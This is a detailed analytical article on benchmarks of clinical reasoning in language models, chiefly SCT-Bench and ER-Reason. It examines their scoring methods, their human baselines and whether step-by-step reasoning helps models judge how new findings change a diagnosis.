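Defenders of SJTs replied in *Evidence-based appraisal of the role of SJTs in selection* (2023). They saw both promise and risks in the new system, but thought Sam and colleagues had given an unbalanced summary of the evidence and drawn mistaken conclusions about the ethnic gap. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Nearly every UK graduate would get a job somewhere, so the SJT mostly decided who got the popular places. Even a test that predicts performance quite well may be a poor way to allocate those places, since patients in unpopular regions also need good doctors.

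UKFPO's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme* confirms that the new system remains in place for 2027. The BMA has been collecting students' views on the system for an upcoming UKFPO review.

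## SCT-Bench and the effect of step-by-step reasoning

In 2025 Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues published SCT-Bench, a script concordance test for language models, in the journal *NEJM AI*. It has 750 questions, about ten times as many as the usual exam for trainees. The best of the ten models they tested did about as well as medical students early in their training and worse than senior residents. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models were overconfident, especially the ones trained to reason step by step. The scores alone are not enough to support either part of that conclusion.

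### How the benchmark works

The questions come from ten datasets collected in several countries. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks that includes this one, reports that they cover internal medicine, emergency medicine, neurology, pediatrics, surgery, psychiatry and physiotherapy. Each question has the usual SCT format, with five possible answers from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the model earns credit by aggregate scoring. The questions stand alone, so a model never has to update its judgment over several successive findings, as it would with a real patient.

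McCoy and colleagues used an unusually large human comparison group of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training), although each person took only one part of the material.

Nine of the ten datasets had never been released before, according to the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* This is an advantage over MedQA, which has been online since 2020 and is probably in many models' training data. It also makes scores on the two harder to compare. A model could score well on MedQA and badly on SCT-Bench because SCT questions need a different kind of judgment, or just because they weren't in its training data.

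That advantage shrinks once the questions are public. Warner and colleagues use a version called SCTPublic. The name suggests that some material stays private, but they count 750 questions in it, the same number as in the whole benchmark. A withheld set would help detect memorization, which would be the likely reason if a new model did much better on the public questions than on withheld ones of the same difficulty.

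### Scores beside those of students and doctors

The preprint covered four models, and the published paper covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the final scores for five of those ten.

| Model | Reasoning model | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.8% | |
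| o1-preview | Yes | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 54.4% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | | 52.1% |

PcMED Project lists a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points beside each published score. These look like standard errors, because the credit for an SCT question typically has a standard deviation of about 0.35, which over 750 questions gives a standard error of 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. If so, the gap of almost 6 percentage points between GPT-4o and o1-preview is unlikely to be chance, and the gap of about 4 between o3 and GPT-4o is probably real too.

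The preprint contrasts these results with the models' much higher scores on multiple-choice exams. Even specialists score well below 100 on an SCT (they averaged 76.7 on the radiation oncology test), so the contrast is less striking than it looks. A model's SCT score can be judged only against people's scores on the same questions.

Accounts of that comparison differ. The preprint reports that models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not perform as well as senior residents or attending physicians. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, which includes an interview with McCoy, ranks the models level with first- or second-year students and below senior students. Pittman writes in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models outperformed medical students, which overstates their performance if senior students are included.

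The gap between models and attending physicians is the hardest to interpret because some of those 300 physicians may have sat on the panels. In Deschênes and colleagues' study, counting the experts' own votes raised their average score by almost six points. Residents are a fairer comparison because they normally don't sit on panels. But the 193 residents were spread over several exams and training years, so few senior residents took any one exam, and the exact gap between them and the best model is uncertain.

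### Strong answers and irrelevant findings

McCoy and colleagues also looked at which answers the models chose and described "striking overconfidence, disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts," in a passage quoted by PcMED Project. The reasoning models overused the two ends of the scale and, in a phrase Pittman quotes from the paper, "underused the 0 response."

The sample case of the woman with vertigo shows how a model might underuse 0. One question asks whether Ménière's syndrome becomes more or less likely when the doctor learns that she recently had a skin lesion removed. This has no obvious bearing on an inner-ear disorder, so 0 looks like the right answer, but a model that looks for a connection can usually come up with one. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that the models tried to justify irrelevant details that experienced clinicians quickly set aside.

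The Gateway reports that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding, and that the models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time, while human clinicians recognized and ignored them. The claim about clinicians is partly circular. If a finding counts as irrelevant because most of the panel answered 0, then the panel is bound to do well on those questions. Scores from doctors who weren't on the panel would be a better test.

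The 90% figure also fits oddly with the best scores. Suppose a model answers 0 on a tenth of the irrelevant findings, and its other answers to them earn a third of a point on average. Its average credit on those questions is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.33 ≈ 0.40

To reach o3's overall score of 67.8%, the model would need an average credit on the remaining 70% of the test of

(0.678 − 0.3 × 0.40) / 0.7 ≈ 0.80

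That is more than the specialists averaged on the radiation oncology test. Either o3 recognized irrelevant findings much more than 10% of the time, or it judged the relevant ones about as well as specialists do. The second would mean that its whole shortfall came from revising hypotheses in response to irrelevant findings. The first seems likelier, in which case the 90% figure would describe a typical or weak model rather than o3. But McCoy told The Gateway that the newer and more powerful reasoning models were especially bad at recognizing irrelevant findings.

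Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, a leading model from early 2025, was among the lowest scorers at 52.1 and may have done no better than someone who answered 0 to every question without reading the cases. On three published SCTs, that approach would have scored between 51.7 and 53.2. The figure for SCT-Bench may differ, but 0 was the panel's most common answer on 24% of the radiation oncology questions, and SCT-Bench seems to have slightly more such questions.

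### Overreaction is not the same as overconfidence

A doctor is 95% sure of a diagnosis, and then a good test comes back negative. That result is a twentieth as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05. The odds fall from 19 to 0.95, and the probability falls to about 49%. A well-calibrated doctor therefore gives the right answer, −2, which is the bottom of the SCT scale. An overconfident colleague who ignores the result stays at 95% and answers 0, so in this case overconfidence leads to an answer in the middle of the scale.

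An SCT answer describes only a belief update. SCT-Bench collects no probabilities and has no record of what happened to the patients, so it can't measure calibration. Too many answers of −2 and +2 would show overreaction to new evidence. Overreaction can produce overconfidence, as in the practitioners whose estimates went from 10% to 70% after a positive stress test, but it can also make someone abandon a correct diagnosis too easily.

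Other evidence, such as the confidence ratings that Bentegeac and colleagues collected, shows that models of that period were overconfident in the ordinary sense, so McCoy and colleagues may well be right about the models. But their benchmark shows a different fault, which could need a different fix. Training a model to state lower confidence might not make it any better at ignoring a removed skin lesion.

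Overreaction is itself only one possible explanation of the extreme answers.

### The same belief, marked differently

Two test takers can agree completely about a finding and still mark different points on the scale because they read the words "much more likely" (+2) differently. Suppose a finding has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a doctor and a model both raise the probability of a diagnosis from 20% to 56%. Of 15 panel members, two answer 0, nine answer +1 and four answer +2. The doctor, who saves +2 for likelihood ratios above 10, picks +1 and gets a full point. The model, which uses +2 for anything above 4, gets 0.44 points.

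Habits like this can greatly affect scores. In Lineberry and colleagues' reanalysis, softening the extreme answers raised people's average scores by almost 20 points, more than the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview.

Some of the trouble with irrelevant findings could have the same cause. Very few findings have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If a detail has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the diagnosis started at 10%, the new probability is just under 12%. A busy doctor would call that no change, but a literal-minded reader would correctly say the diagnosis is now more likely. The panel's 0 means something closer to "not enough to matter," and nobody tells the model how large a change has to be to matter.

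The rate at which a model treats irrelevant findings as significant doesn't show whether it reads 0 strictly or can't spot irrelevance. For example, two models could each answer 0 on 10% of the roughly 225 irrelevant findings, giving both a 90% error rate on them. If the first model also answers 0 on 10% of the 525 other findings, it is using 0 without regard to relevance, and about three in ten of its zeros are correct. If the second answers 0 on only 1% of the others, about four in five of its zeros are correct, so it can tell irrelevant findings from relevant ones despite having the same error rate.

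Some errors can't be explained by how a model uses the scale, such as answering −2 or +2 when a finding is irrelevant, or saying that a finding supports a diagnosis when it counts against it. Researchers could check how much of the gap these errors explain by scoring only the direction of each answer (down, unchanged or up). They could also tell the model how often panels use each of the five answers, without revealing the answers to particular questions. If its score then rose to the level of the residents, it had mostly misunderstood the scale, but if it started answering 0 on the wrong questions, the problem would be how it interprets the findings.

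The most informative change would be to ask for a probability before and after each finding. The likelihood ratio implied by the two answers would then measure the size of the model's update, with no labels to interpret. But the panel members would have to give probabilities too, and Morgan and colleagues' survey suggests that many of their estimates would be poor.

### What the question suggests

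People who sit an SCT usually get instructions on what 0 means, and often some practice. They may also know that test writers include findings that make no difference. A language model has only the prompt. In conversation, when someone names a diagnosis and then immediately mentions a finding, listeners ordinarily assume the two are related.

Exam questions strengthen that assumption. The writer of a MedQA item picks details that point to one answer, so a test taker does well by using nearly all of them. Pittman connects McCoy and colleagues' results to OpenAI's argument that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it should admit uncertainty. A model that earns a point only for choosing the right letter may also learn that clues are there to be used. Overreaction would then be a habit learned from exams, and a clear instruction might partly correct it.

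PcMED Project reports that o3 did best across the prompting conditions that McCoy and colleagues tried, so its top position didn't depend on a single wording. But a wording that explained the scale better could still raise or lower all the models' scores together.

The labels are a particular worry because the benchmark combines datasets from ten sources. On the original SCT scale, +2 meant that a diagnosis was certain or almost certain. On the scale that Warner and colleagues describe, it means "much more likely," which is far easier to satisfy. If any of the panels answered under the old labels and the models answered under the new ones, the models would choose the ends of the scale more often than the experts, even if they agreed with them about every patient.

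Small changes in format affect models' scores on other medical tests. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the answer options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. On a test of 100 questions written to catch inflexible reasoning, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points across repeated runs in the same order. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffling, and by 3 and 2 points respectively without it. SCT answers have a natural order that nobody would shuffle in a real exam, but the result is still a reason to try several wordings of the scale before concluding much from how often a model uses each point on it.

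The wording also matters for questions about tests and treatments. A model that answers +2 to a proposed scan may rate disease as very likely, or it may give more weight than the panel does to the risk of missing it. McCoy told The Gateway that he and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford are building a second test for tendencies of this kind, such as how aggressively a model orders tests and how it weighs a patient's risk of death against the risk of disability. These tendencies reflect values as much as confidence, and an SCT score mixes the two.

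### When the panel is wrong

A model that interprets a finding better than the expert panel does loses points on SCT-Bench. Panels make mistakes, and Argentine gastroenterologists who retook an SCT after nine months agreed only modestly with their own earlier answers.

Random mistakes of that sort can't explain why models score below residents. If panel members sometimes answer carelessly, the scoring key becomes noisier for everyone who takes the test. Doctors gain an advantage over models only from mistakes that doctors share, such as a false rule of thumb that they all learned in training.

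The best evidence about shared mistakes among doctors suggests that the models did overreact. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the median practitioner treated a positive stress test as eight to ten times stronger evidence of heart disease than it is. If the SCT-Bench panels had the same weakness, their answers would already be too strong, and a model that read the evidence correctly would choose milder answers than the panel, but the models chose stronger ones. This argument has limits, because the same survey found that practitioners updated about correctly on average after a urine culture, and because the panels may have overreacted less to the less dramatic findings in an SCT.

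Irrelevant findings are different because the panel could be wrong to dismiss them. Doctors may overlook a weak association that a model has learned from the research literature. A specialist could use published likelihood ratios to check who was right on any of these questions. Checking even 50 of the roughly 225 would show whether the models were mostly inventing connections or sometimes finding real ones. Reading the models' explanations would help less than one might hope, because a model's written reasoning can be plausible even if it had no effect on the answer.

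Single-answer benchmarks have bad answer keys too. Warner and colleagues had a practicing physician review samples from four of them, and the physician found MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph. Anyone who reads such a question can spot that flaw, but a panel's shared mistake can't be seen in its votes, which look just like those of a panel that is right.

### Does reasoning step by step make it worse?

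The preprint's most surprising result was that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and it did better than GPT-4o on other medical benchmarks. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking may make it less flexible when a case is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to connect a diagnosis to an irrelevant detail, and each step can make the connection look stronger.

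The published scores give this idea only weak support. The four reasoning models in the table average 58.4%, below GPT-4o's 63.9%, but one of them, o3, beat GPT-4o. The models also come from three companies and differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Testing one model with and without step-by-step instructions is a cleaner comparison. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length unless asked to, reportedly got 86.4% of MedQA questions right when it answered directly and 93.0% when it reasoned step by step. On the public SCT questions, its score reportedly went from 77.7% to 74.7%, a change that was not statistically significant.

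If these secondhand figures are right, reasoning helped a great deal on MedQA and did not help on the SCT, but they don't show that it hurt. If the test used all 750 questions, had standard errors like those in McCoy and colleagues' study, and the two runs are treated as independent, the true change could range from a loss of 6 or 7 points to a gain of about half a point. With fewer questions, the range would be wider.

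The lack of improvement may also reflect a ceiling on SCT scores. GPT-4.1 had almost 14 points left to gain on MedQA when it answered directly, but 77.7% may already be near the practical maximum on an SCT, since the specialists on the radiation oncology test averaged 76.7. Once a model agrees with the panel about as often as the panel's members agree with each other, better reasoning can no longer raise its score. A model could even lose points by reasoning more carefully, if it worked out the correct likelihood ratio and the panel had relied on a first impression.

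It is tempting to set GPT-4.1's 77.7% beside the 63.6% that GPT-4o scored in the preprint and conclude that models improved by 14 points in a single generation. The two numbers come from separate experiments, with different prompts and possibly different questions, and the choice of questions alone can produce a gap of that size. Take a question on which 12 of 15 panel members choose +1, two choose 0 and one chooses +2. The expected credit of a randomly chosen panel member is

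(12 × 1 + 2 × 2/12 + 1 × 1/12) / 15 ≈ 0.83

On the earlier question about hypertension, where the votes split nine, three, two and one, the same calculation gave 0.70. An expert with the same judgment would score 13 points higher on a test made of the first kind of question than on a test made of the second. Measuring progress would require running both models on the same questions with the same prompt. Even then, GPT-4.1's training data might include questions that were still unreleased when OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

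*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) compared direct and step-by-step answers on a much larger scale, although not on SCT questions. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included classifying a disease, extracting facts from notes and answering questions. Average scores fell for 82 of the models (86.3%) when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point.

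Step-by-step reasoning lowered weaker models' scores more than stronger ones', and the losses grew with the length of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues compared direct and step-by-step answers to the same items, so item difficulty alone doesn't explain why longer reasoning did worse, though reasoning might still lower scores most on harder items. Some of the loss could also come from the scoring. Several tasks are scored on an exact list of facts or close overlap with a reference text, and a model may phrase its final answer differently after writing a page of reasoning.

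They found that step-by-step reasoning did less harm when it mentioned more of the medical concepts in the original text, which shows why the results don't transfer easily to an SCT. Extracting facts from a note requires covering every detail. On an SCT, a model might go wrong by discussing an irrelevant detail at length, such as a removed skin lesion in a patient with vertigo.

### Newer models in Medmarks

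Warner and colleagues tested 61 models in 71 configurations, and SCT-Bench was one of the 19 benchmarks they scored automatically. They rank models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks with weights proportional to the logarithm of each benchmark's size. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at 0.66, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.64. These ranks are very weak evidence about judgment under uncertainty. SCT-Bench carries only about a twentieth of the total weight, so a model could be near the bottom on it and still rank first.

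The suite does include a good experiment on reasoning, in which Warner and colleagues ran each of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. As effort increased, the larger model's overall win rate rose from 0.552 to 0.577 to 0.587, and the smaller model's rose from 0.482 to 0.520 to 0.536. Scores improved on almost every benchmark. SCT-Bench isn't one of the two exceptions they name, so the gpt-oss models apparently did no worse on the SCT when they reasoned for longer. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally damages SCT performance, because only the effort setting changed.

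The two exceptions were PubMedQA, in which a model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe, and a test in which the right response is to recognize that none of the offered answers is correct. Both sometimes require a model to hold back from the more definite options, as an irrelevant finding on an SCT does. Two benchmarks out of 19 could easily be a coincidence, but researchers could look for the same pattern in SCT-Bench by checking whether extra reasoning raises scores on relevant findings but lowers them on irrelevant ones, which an average over all 750 questions would hide.

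Warner and colleagues also compared models released in two versions, one trained to reason and one trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions usually had higher win rates. In the Ministral family, the reasoning version did worse at two of the three sizes, and Warner and colleagues can't tell whether poor training caused this. Models also tended to write more on questions they got wrong. Since raising the effort setting improved scores, this is probably because hard questions lead to long reasoning. Hard questions could also explain some of the long, unsuccessful chains in Wu and colleagues' study.

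SCT scores from Medmarks aren't exactly comparable with McCoy and colleagues' scores either. Warner and colleagues reused each benchmark's original prompt where one existed, and added an instruction to think step by step if the prompt didn't specify an answer format. A model without reasoning training might therefore answer directly in one study and reason first in the other.

The Medmarks paper appeared in May 2026, but its top-ranked models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from 2025. A few others, such as Jamba2 Mini and MedGemma 1.5, date from January 2026. The Medmarks team plans to keep adding models to a public leaderboard. McCoy and colleagues' detailed findings about extreme answers and irrelevant details come from older models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which came out in the spring of 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and a newer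 model with the same overall score as o3 could have lost its points on different questions.

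## ER-Reason and belief updates on emergency cases

Each question on SCT-Bench is independent of the others. In an emergency room, a doctor gets the pulse first, blood tests an hour later and a scan after that, and has to keep several diagnoses in mind throughout. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from real emergency records that follows this process more closely. Its coauthors include Ahmed Alaa, who had urged developers to check medical benchmarks against patient records, and Liam McCoy, who led the work on SCT-Bench.

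ER-Reason takes its definition of clinical reasoning from a 1959 paper by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted. Under this definition, a doctor starts with a list of possible diagnoses and revises the probability of each as evidence comes in. A model that names the right disease may still have reasoned badly if it misjudged the evidence and got lucky.

### From emergency notes to test items

The records come from 3,984 visits to the emergency room of the University of California, San Francisco, between March 2022 and March 2024. The team picked 194 of these visits at random, according to *ER-REASON* (Molina, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), the description published with the data. The collection includes only visits whose files also held a discharge summary from an earlier hospital stay, so the patients were probably sicker than typical emergency room patients.

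Emergency physicians turned each visit into a case with a one-sentence summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and one finding for each diagnosis. They knew the final diagnosis when they wrote the cases, which may have influenced the findings they chose. At each step, the model receives one finding, scores how it changes the likelihood of its paired diagnosis from −2 to +2, and then ranks the whole list again. From the second step on, the prompt also includes the previous ranking. Of the 194 cases, 78 have five steps, 50 have four, 65 have three and one has two, for a total of 787 items.

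The two descriptions of the test differ on how many scores there are. According to Molina and colleagues, the physicians scored all five diagnoses at every step. That would have produced more than 3,000 scores even if each case had only as many diagnoses as steps. The prompt also has the model update only the diagnosis paired with the new finding. If there is one score per step, each diagnosis is scored only once per case. The individual updates are then much like ordinary SCT items with a growing patient history, and any later change in belief about a diagnosis appears only in the rankings.

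The growing history is still a useful addition, because a doctor has to notice when a new finding mostly repeats what an earlier one showed. Examinees on a traditional SCT instead have to disregard each finding before judging the next. The labels are also better, because all five describe a change, from "strongly decreases" to "strongly increases", and the prompt defines 0 as no meaningful change in likelihood. This leaves less reason to answer +1 for a trivial association, though "strongly" is still undefined.

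ER-Reason presents the findings in a fixed order and requires an update after each one. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) instead lets models decide when to stop. They see ten candidate diagnoses and one finding per turn, and each turn they choose whether to wait for more evidence or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

### A case in steps

In the sample case that Mehandru and colleagues present, GPT-5.2 Thinking receives four findings one at a time. It ends with the correct diagnosis, so it would have received full marks if only the final diagnosis were graded. But comparing its scores, reasons and rankings with a physician's reveals mistakes at the steps in between.

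A made-up case shows how the scoring works. A 45-year-old woman has a fever and pain under her right ribs.

| Step | Diagnosis | New finding | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | Heart rate of 115 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Pneumonia | No cough | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Kidney infection | No white cells or bacteria in the urine | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | Hepatitis | Slightly raised liver enzymes | +1 | +2 |
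| 5 | Gallbladder inflammation | Gallstones and a thickened gallbladder wall on ultrasound | +2 | +2 |

The model's first answer is the kind of mistake SCT-Bench found. A fast heart rate occurs with a clot in the lungs, but fever alone can explain it. The third and fourth answers are in the right direction but are the wrong size.

### Weighted kappa and rank correlation

To score the updates, Mehandru and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which measures how much closer the model comes to the physicians than it would by chance:

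kappa = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E), where w = |physicians' score − model's score| / 4

The sums run over every pair of scores. O is the number of items on which that pair occurred. E is the number we would expect if the model's answers were shuffled at random among the items. The weight w is 0 for an exact match, 0.25 for a gap of one point and 1 for a gap of four, so answering +2 when the physicians chose +1 is penalized far less than answering +2 when they chose −2.

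In the made-up case, the gaps are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.6 points. Pairing each of the model's five answers with each of the physicians' five gives an average gap of 1.64. Dividing both by 4 changes nothing, so

kappa = 1 − 0.6 / 1.64 ≈ 0.63

The model matched the physicians exactly on only two of the five items. Suppose a second model matched them on the first four but answered −2 to the ultrasound, where they answered +2. Its kappa would be 0.50, lower than the first model's, despite twice as many exact matches. (The real test calculates kappa over many cases and then averages it across steps.)

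Someone who answers 0 to every question gets a kappa of exactly zero, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing. This is a clear improvement on aggregate scoring, under which the same strategy earned more than 50 points on three published SCTs. But kappa still depends on how a model uses the scale. On the made-up case, a model that got every direction right would score 0.71 if it never went beyond −1 and +1, and 0.78 if it used only −2, 0 and +2.

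The rankings need a different measure, Spearman's rank correlation. For a list of k diagnoses,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (k × (k² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the physicians rank five diagnoses with gallbladder inflammation first and hepatitis second, and the model swaps those two, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / 120 = 0.90. Swapping the two least likely diagnoses also gives 0.90, although that mistake would hardly affect the patient. In a case with three diagnoses, a single swap of neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.50. Mehandru and colleagues therefore also report how often the model's top diagnosis was right.

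None of these measures can test calibration. A model that puts gallbladder inflammation at 51% and hepatitis at 49% produces the same ranking as one that puts them at 95% and 5%.

### Results with and without the physicians' reasons

Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from December 2025. They ran the test once without help and once with a physician's one-sentence rationale for the score at the current step. The correlations in the table are for the final ranking in each case.

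| Model | Kappa | Kappa with rationale | Rank correlation | Rank correlation with rationale | Top diagnosis right | Top diagnosis right with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 70.1% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 62.4% | 75.8% |
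| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 63.4% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 64.2% | 78.9% |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 49.5% | 70.6% |

Without help, the first seven models have kappa scores too close to rank with confidence, since their 95% intervals all overlap. Only Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, is clearly behind.

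The rationales helped every model on every measure. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may have the medical knowledge but not the ability to structure and update their beliefs. They argue that the rationales explain the evidence without adding clinical information, but this is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples. It explains that pulmonary embolism does not classically cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". A model might not have known or thought of that fact about tenderness, and the quoted phrase gives away part of the ranking.

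The rationales were also written to explain the scores that the models had to predict, so they could improve a model's predictions whatever its weakness was. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may work partly by directing the model's attention to the most relevant diagnosis. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could remove any conclusion about likelihood or rank from the rationales, and sometimes supply a plausible but mistaken rationale. If a model followed the mistaken rationales just as readily, it would be deferring to the physician, and its gains from the good ones would be little evidence of how it reasons.

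No model scored above 0.81, even when given a physician's explanation, which usually makes the direction of the update clear. Much of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from confusing mild changes with strong ones. Scoring only the direction of each update would test this.

In a third version of the test, the models also received the rationales from all earlier steps. Their rankings, averaged over all steps, improved again, but kappa fell slightly for all eight models. This makes sense if the rationales act as hints, because comments on the other diagnoses help to order the list but not to score the current finding.

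### Do mistakes build up?

The models' top diagnosis was right less often at later steps. GPT-5.2 went from 73% at the first step to 69% at the fifth, and Phi-4 fell from 68% to 44%. These figures mix cases of different lengths, and only the 78 longest cases, which have more diagnoses to choose from, have a fifth step. But Mehandru and colleagues split the cases by length and still found a decline, which they attribute to early ranking mistakes that carry over into later steps.

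That is plausible, since the model has its previous ranking in front of it. But when the models received all the findings at once and had to pick a diagnosis, they were right in 53% to 62% of cases, and seven of the eight did better when they worked through the case step by step. We would expect the opposite if sequential updating were the main weakness. The comparison isn't clean, because the all-at-once prompt allowed only the name of a diagnosis, while the step-by-step version had the models write out scores, reasons and rankings. A more direct test would be to replace the model's previous ranking with the physicians' at each step to see whether the decline disappears.

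### Reasoning models and consistency

SCT-Bench left it unclear whether reasoning step by step hurts performance, partly because the models it compared differed in many other ways. ER-Reason allows two much better comparisons, because it tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without extended reasoning. The versions without it had to give each score before the sentence explaining it, so they could not reason in writing before scoring.

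For GPT-5.2, reasoning made no significant difference to kappa (p = 0.455) or to the rankings averaged over all steps (p = 0.192). For Claude, it lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.59, a small but statistically significant loss. Reasoning improved each model's results on the final diagnosis by less than one percentage point. Mehandru and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which reasoning models had a significant advantage on sequential cases with fixed answers.

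The study did not vary how long the models could reason, so a larger allowance might have changed the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run as a reasoning model, had a limit of 1,500 output tokens (word fragments) on this task, compared with 10,000 for most of the other reasoning models, and may have run out of tokens.

ER-Reason also tested whether each model's updates matched its own rankings. If a model rates a finding as making pneumonia more likely, pneumonia should not drop down its list. GPT-5.2 was consistent 100% of the time and most others at least 97%, but the figure was 91.8% for Phi-4 and 87.4% for Claude 4.5 Thinking. Consistency is desirable, but it is a minimal requirement, because a model that misreads a heart rate as evidence of a clot and then moves pulmonary embolism up its list still passes.

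Claude 4.5 Thinking had 737 non-zero updates in this analysis, against 418 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Mehandru and colleagues think reasoning may make a model update in one direction or the other more often, which would fit the shortage of zeros on SCT-Bench. But GPT-5.2 had fewer non-zero updates with reasoning (323) than without (354).

The counts are puzzling because, taken at face value, they mean that GPT-5.2 answered 0 on more than half of the 787 items and Claude 4.5 Thinking on about 6%, yet the two models' kappas differ by only 0.03. Perhaps the analysis left out updates that didn't change a diagnosis's rank. If so, a low count might only mean that a model's rankings were stable. But Claude's count of 737 is higher than the number of steps (593) that have an earlier ranking to compare with. Until someone publishes how often each model chose each score, these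 counts are weak evidence about overreaction.

### Two physicians and one consensus

Two emergency physicians scored every item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. Comparing this figure with a kappa of 0.69 can't show that models agree with doctors better than doctors agree with each other, because exact agreement and kappa are on different scales. In the made-up case, exact agreement was 40% when kappa was 0.63 and 80% when kappa was 0.50. Mehandru and colleagues report neither a kappa for the two physicians nor exact agreement for the models.

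ER-Reason cites a kappa of 0.51 between physicians in a study by Brodeur and colleagues, but those physicians were scoring lists of diagnoses, which is a different task.

The two physicians' final rankings correlated at 0.77 with each other, while the models' rankings correlated at 0.44 to 0.63 with the consensus. Mehandru and colleagues wanted models to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other, and no model did so without a rationale. When given the rationale for the current step, only o4-mini and the two versions of GPT-5.2 reached the physicians' level. When the models also had the rationales from all earlier steps, every model except Phi-4 reached it.

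Even here, the physicians were compared with each other and the models with the consensus. A consensus should contain fewer careless answers than one physician's scores, so anyone with good judgment should match it more often. The two physicians also helped to create it. Suppose the third physician settled every disagreement by siding with one of the other two, and chose each equally often. Each would then match the consensus on the 52.6% of items where the two agreed plus half of the remaining 47.4%, or about 76%. That figure is too high for a human baseline because it counts the physicians' own votes, while 52.6% is probably too low. A fair baseline would come from a few more emergency physicians who took the whole test but did not help to create the consensus.

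The consensus also removes what makes an SCT unusual, which is that credit depends on how many panel members chose each answer. In the earlier example about transient ischemic attacks and hypertension, most of the 15 panel members chose +1, but 0 and +2 also earned partial credit, and 0 earned more because more members chose it. ER-Reason would record +1 and treat 0 and +2 as equally wrong, and it would do the same if all 15 experts had chosen +1. This avoids the worst feature of aggregate scoring, equal credit for opposite answers. But it assumes that each item has a single best answer with near misses around it, even though two specialists disagreed about nearly half of the items.

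Mehandru and colleagues used three physicians because the work needs specialists and takes a lot of their time. Full panels of 15 would have meant almost 12,000 scores. An easier improvement would be to publish the first two physicians' original answers, since the released file contains only the adjudicated scores. Researchers could then compare the models' errors on the roughly 373 items where the physicians disagreed with their errors on the 414 where they agreed. Errors where the physicians agreed would be much stronger evidence of poor judgment, because errors where they disagreed might often be defensible readings of an ambiguous finding. The data also include the emergency doctor's final recorded diagnosis, which would help to show whether the physicians or the model had been closer to correct.

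## Situational judgment tests for people given to chatbots

A situational judgment test comes with a scoring key and often with the scores of real candidates, so researchers can give one to a chatbot without recruiting their own panel. An early study of this kind, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), compared five chatbots with 276 pilot applicants on a German test of teamwork.

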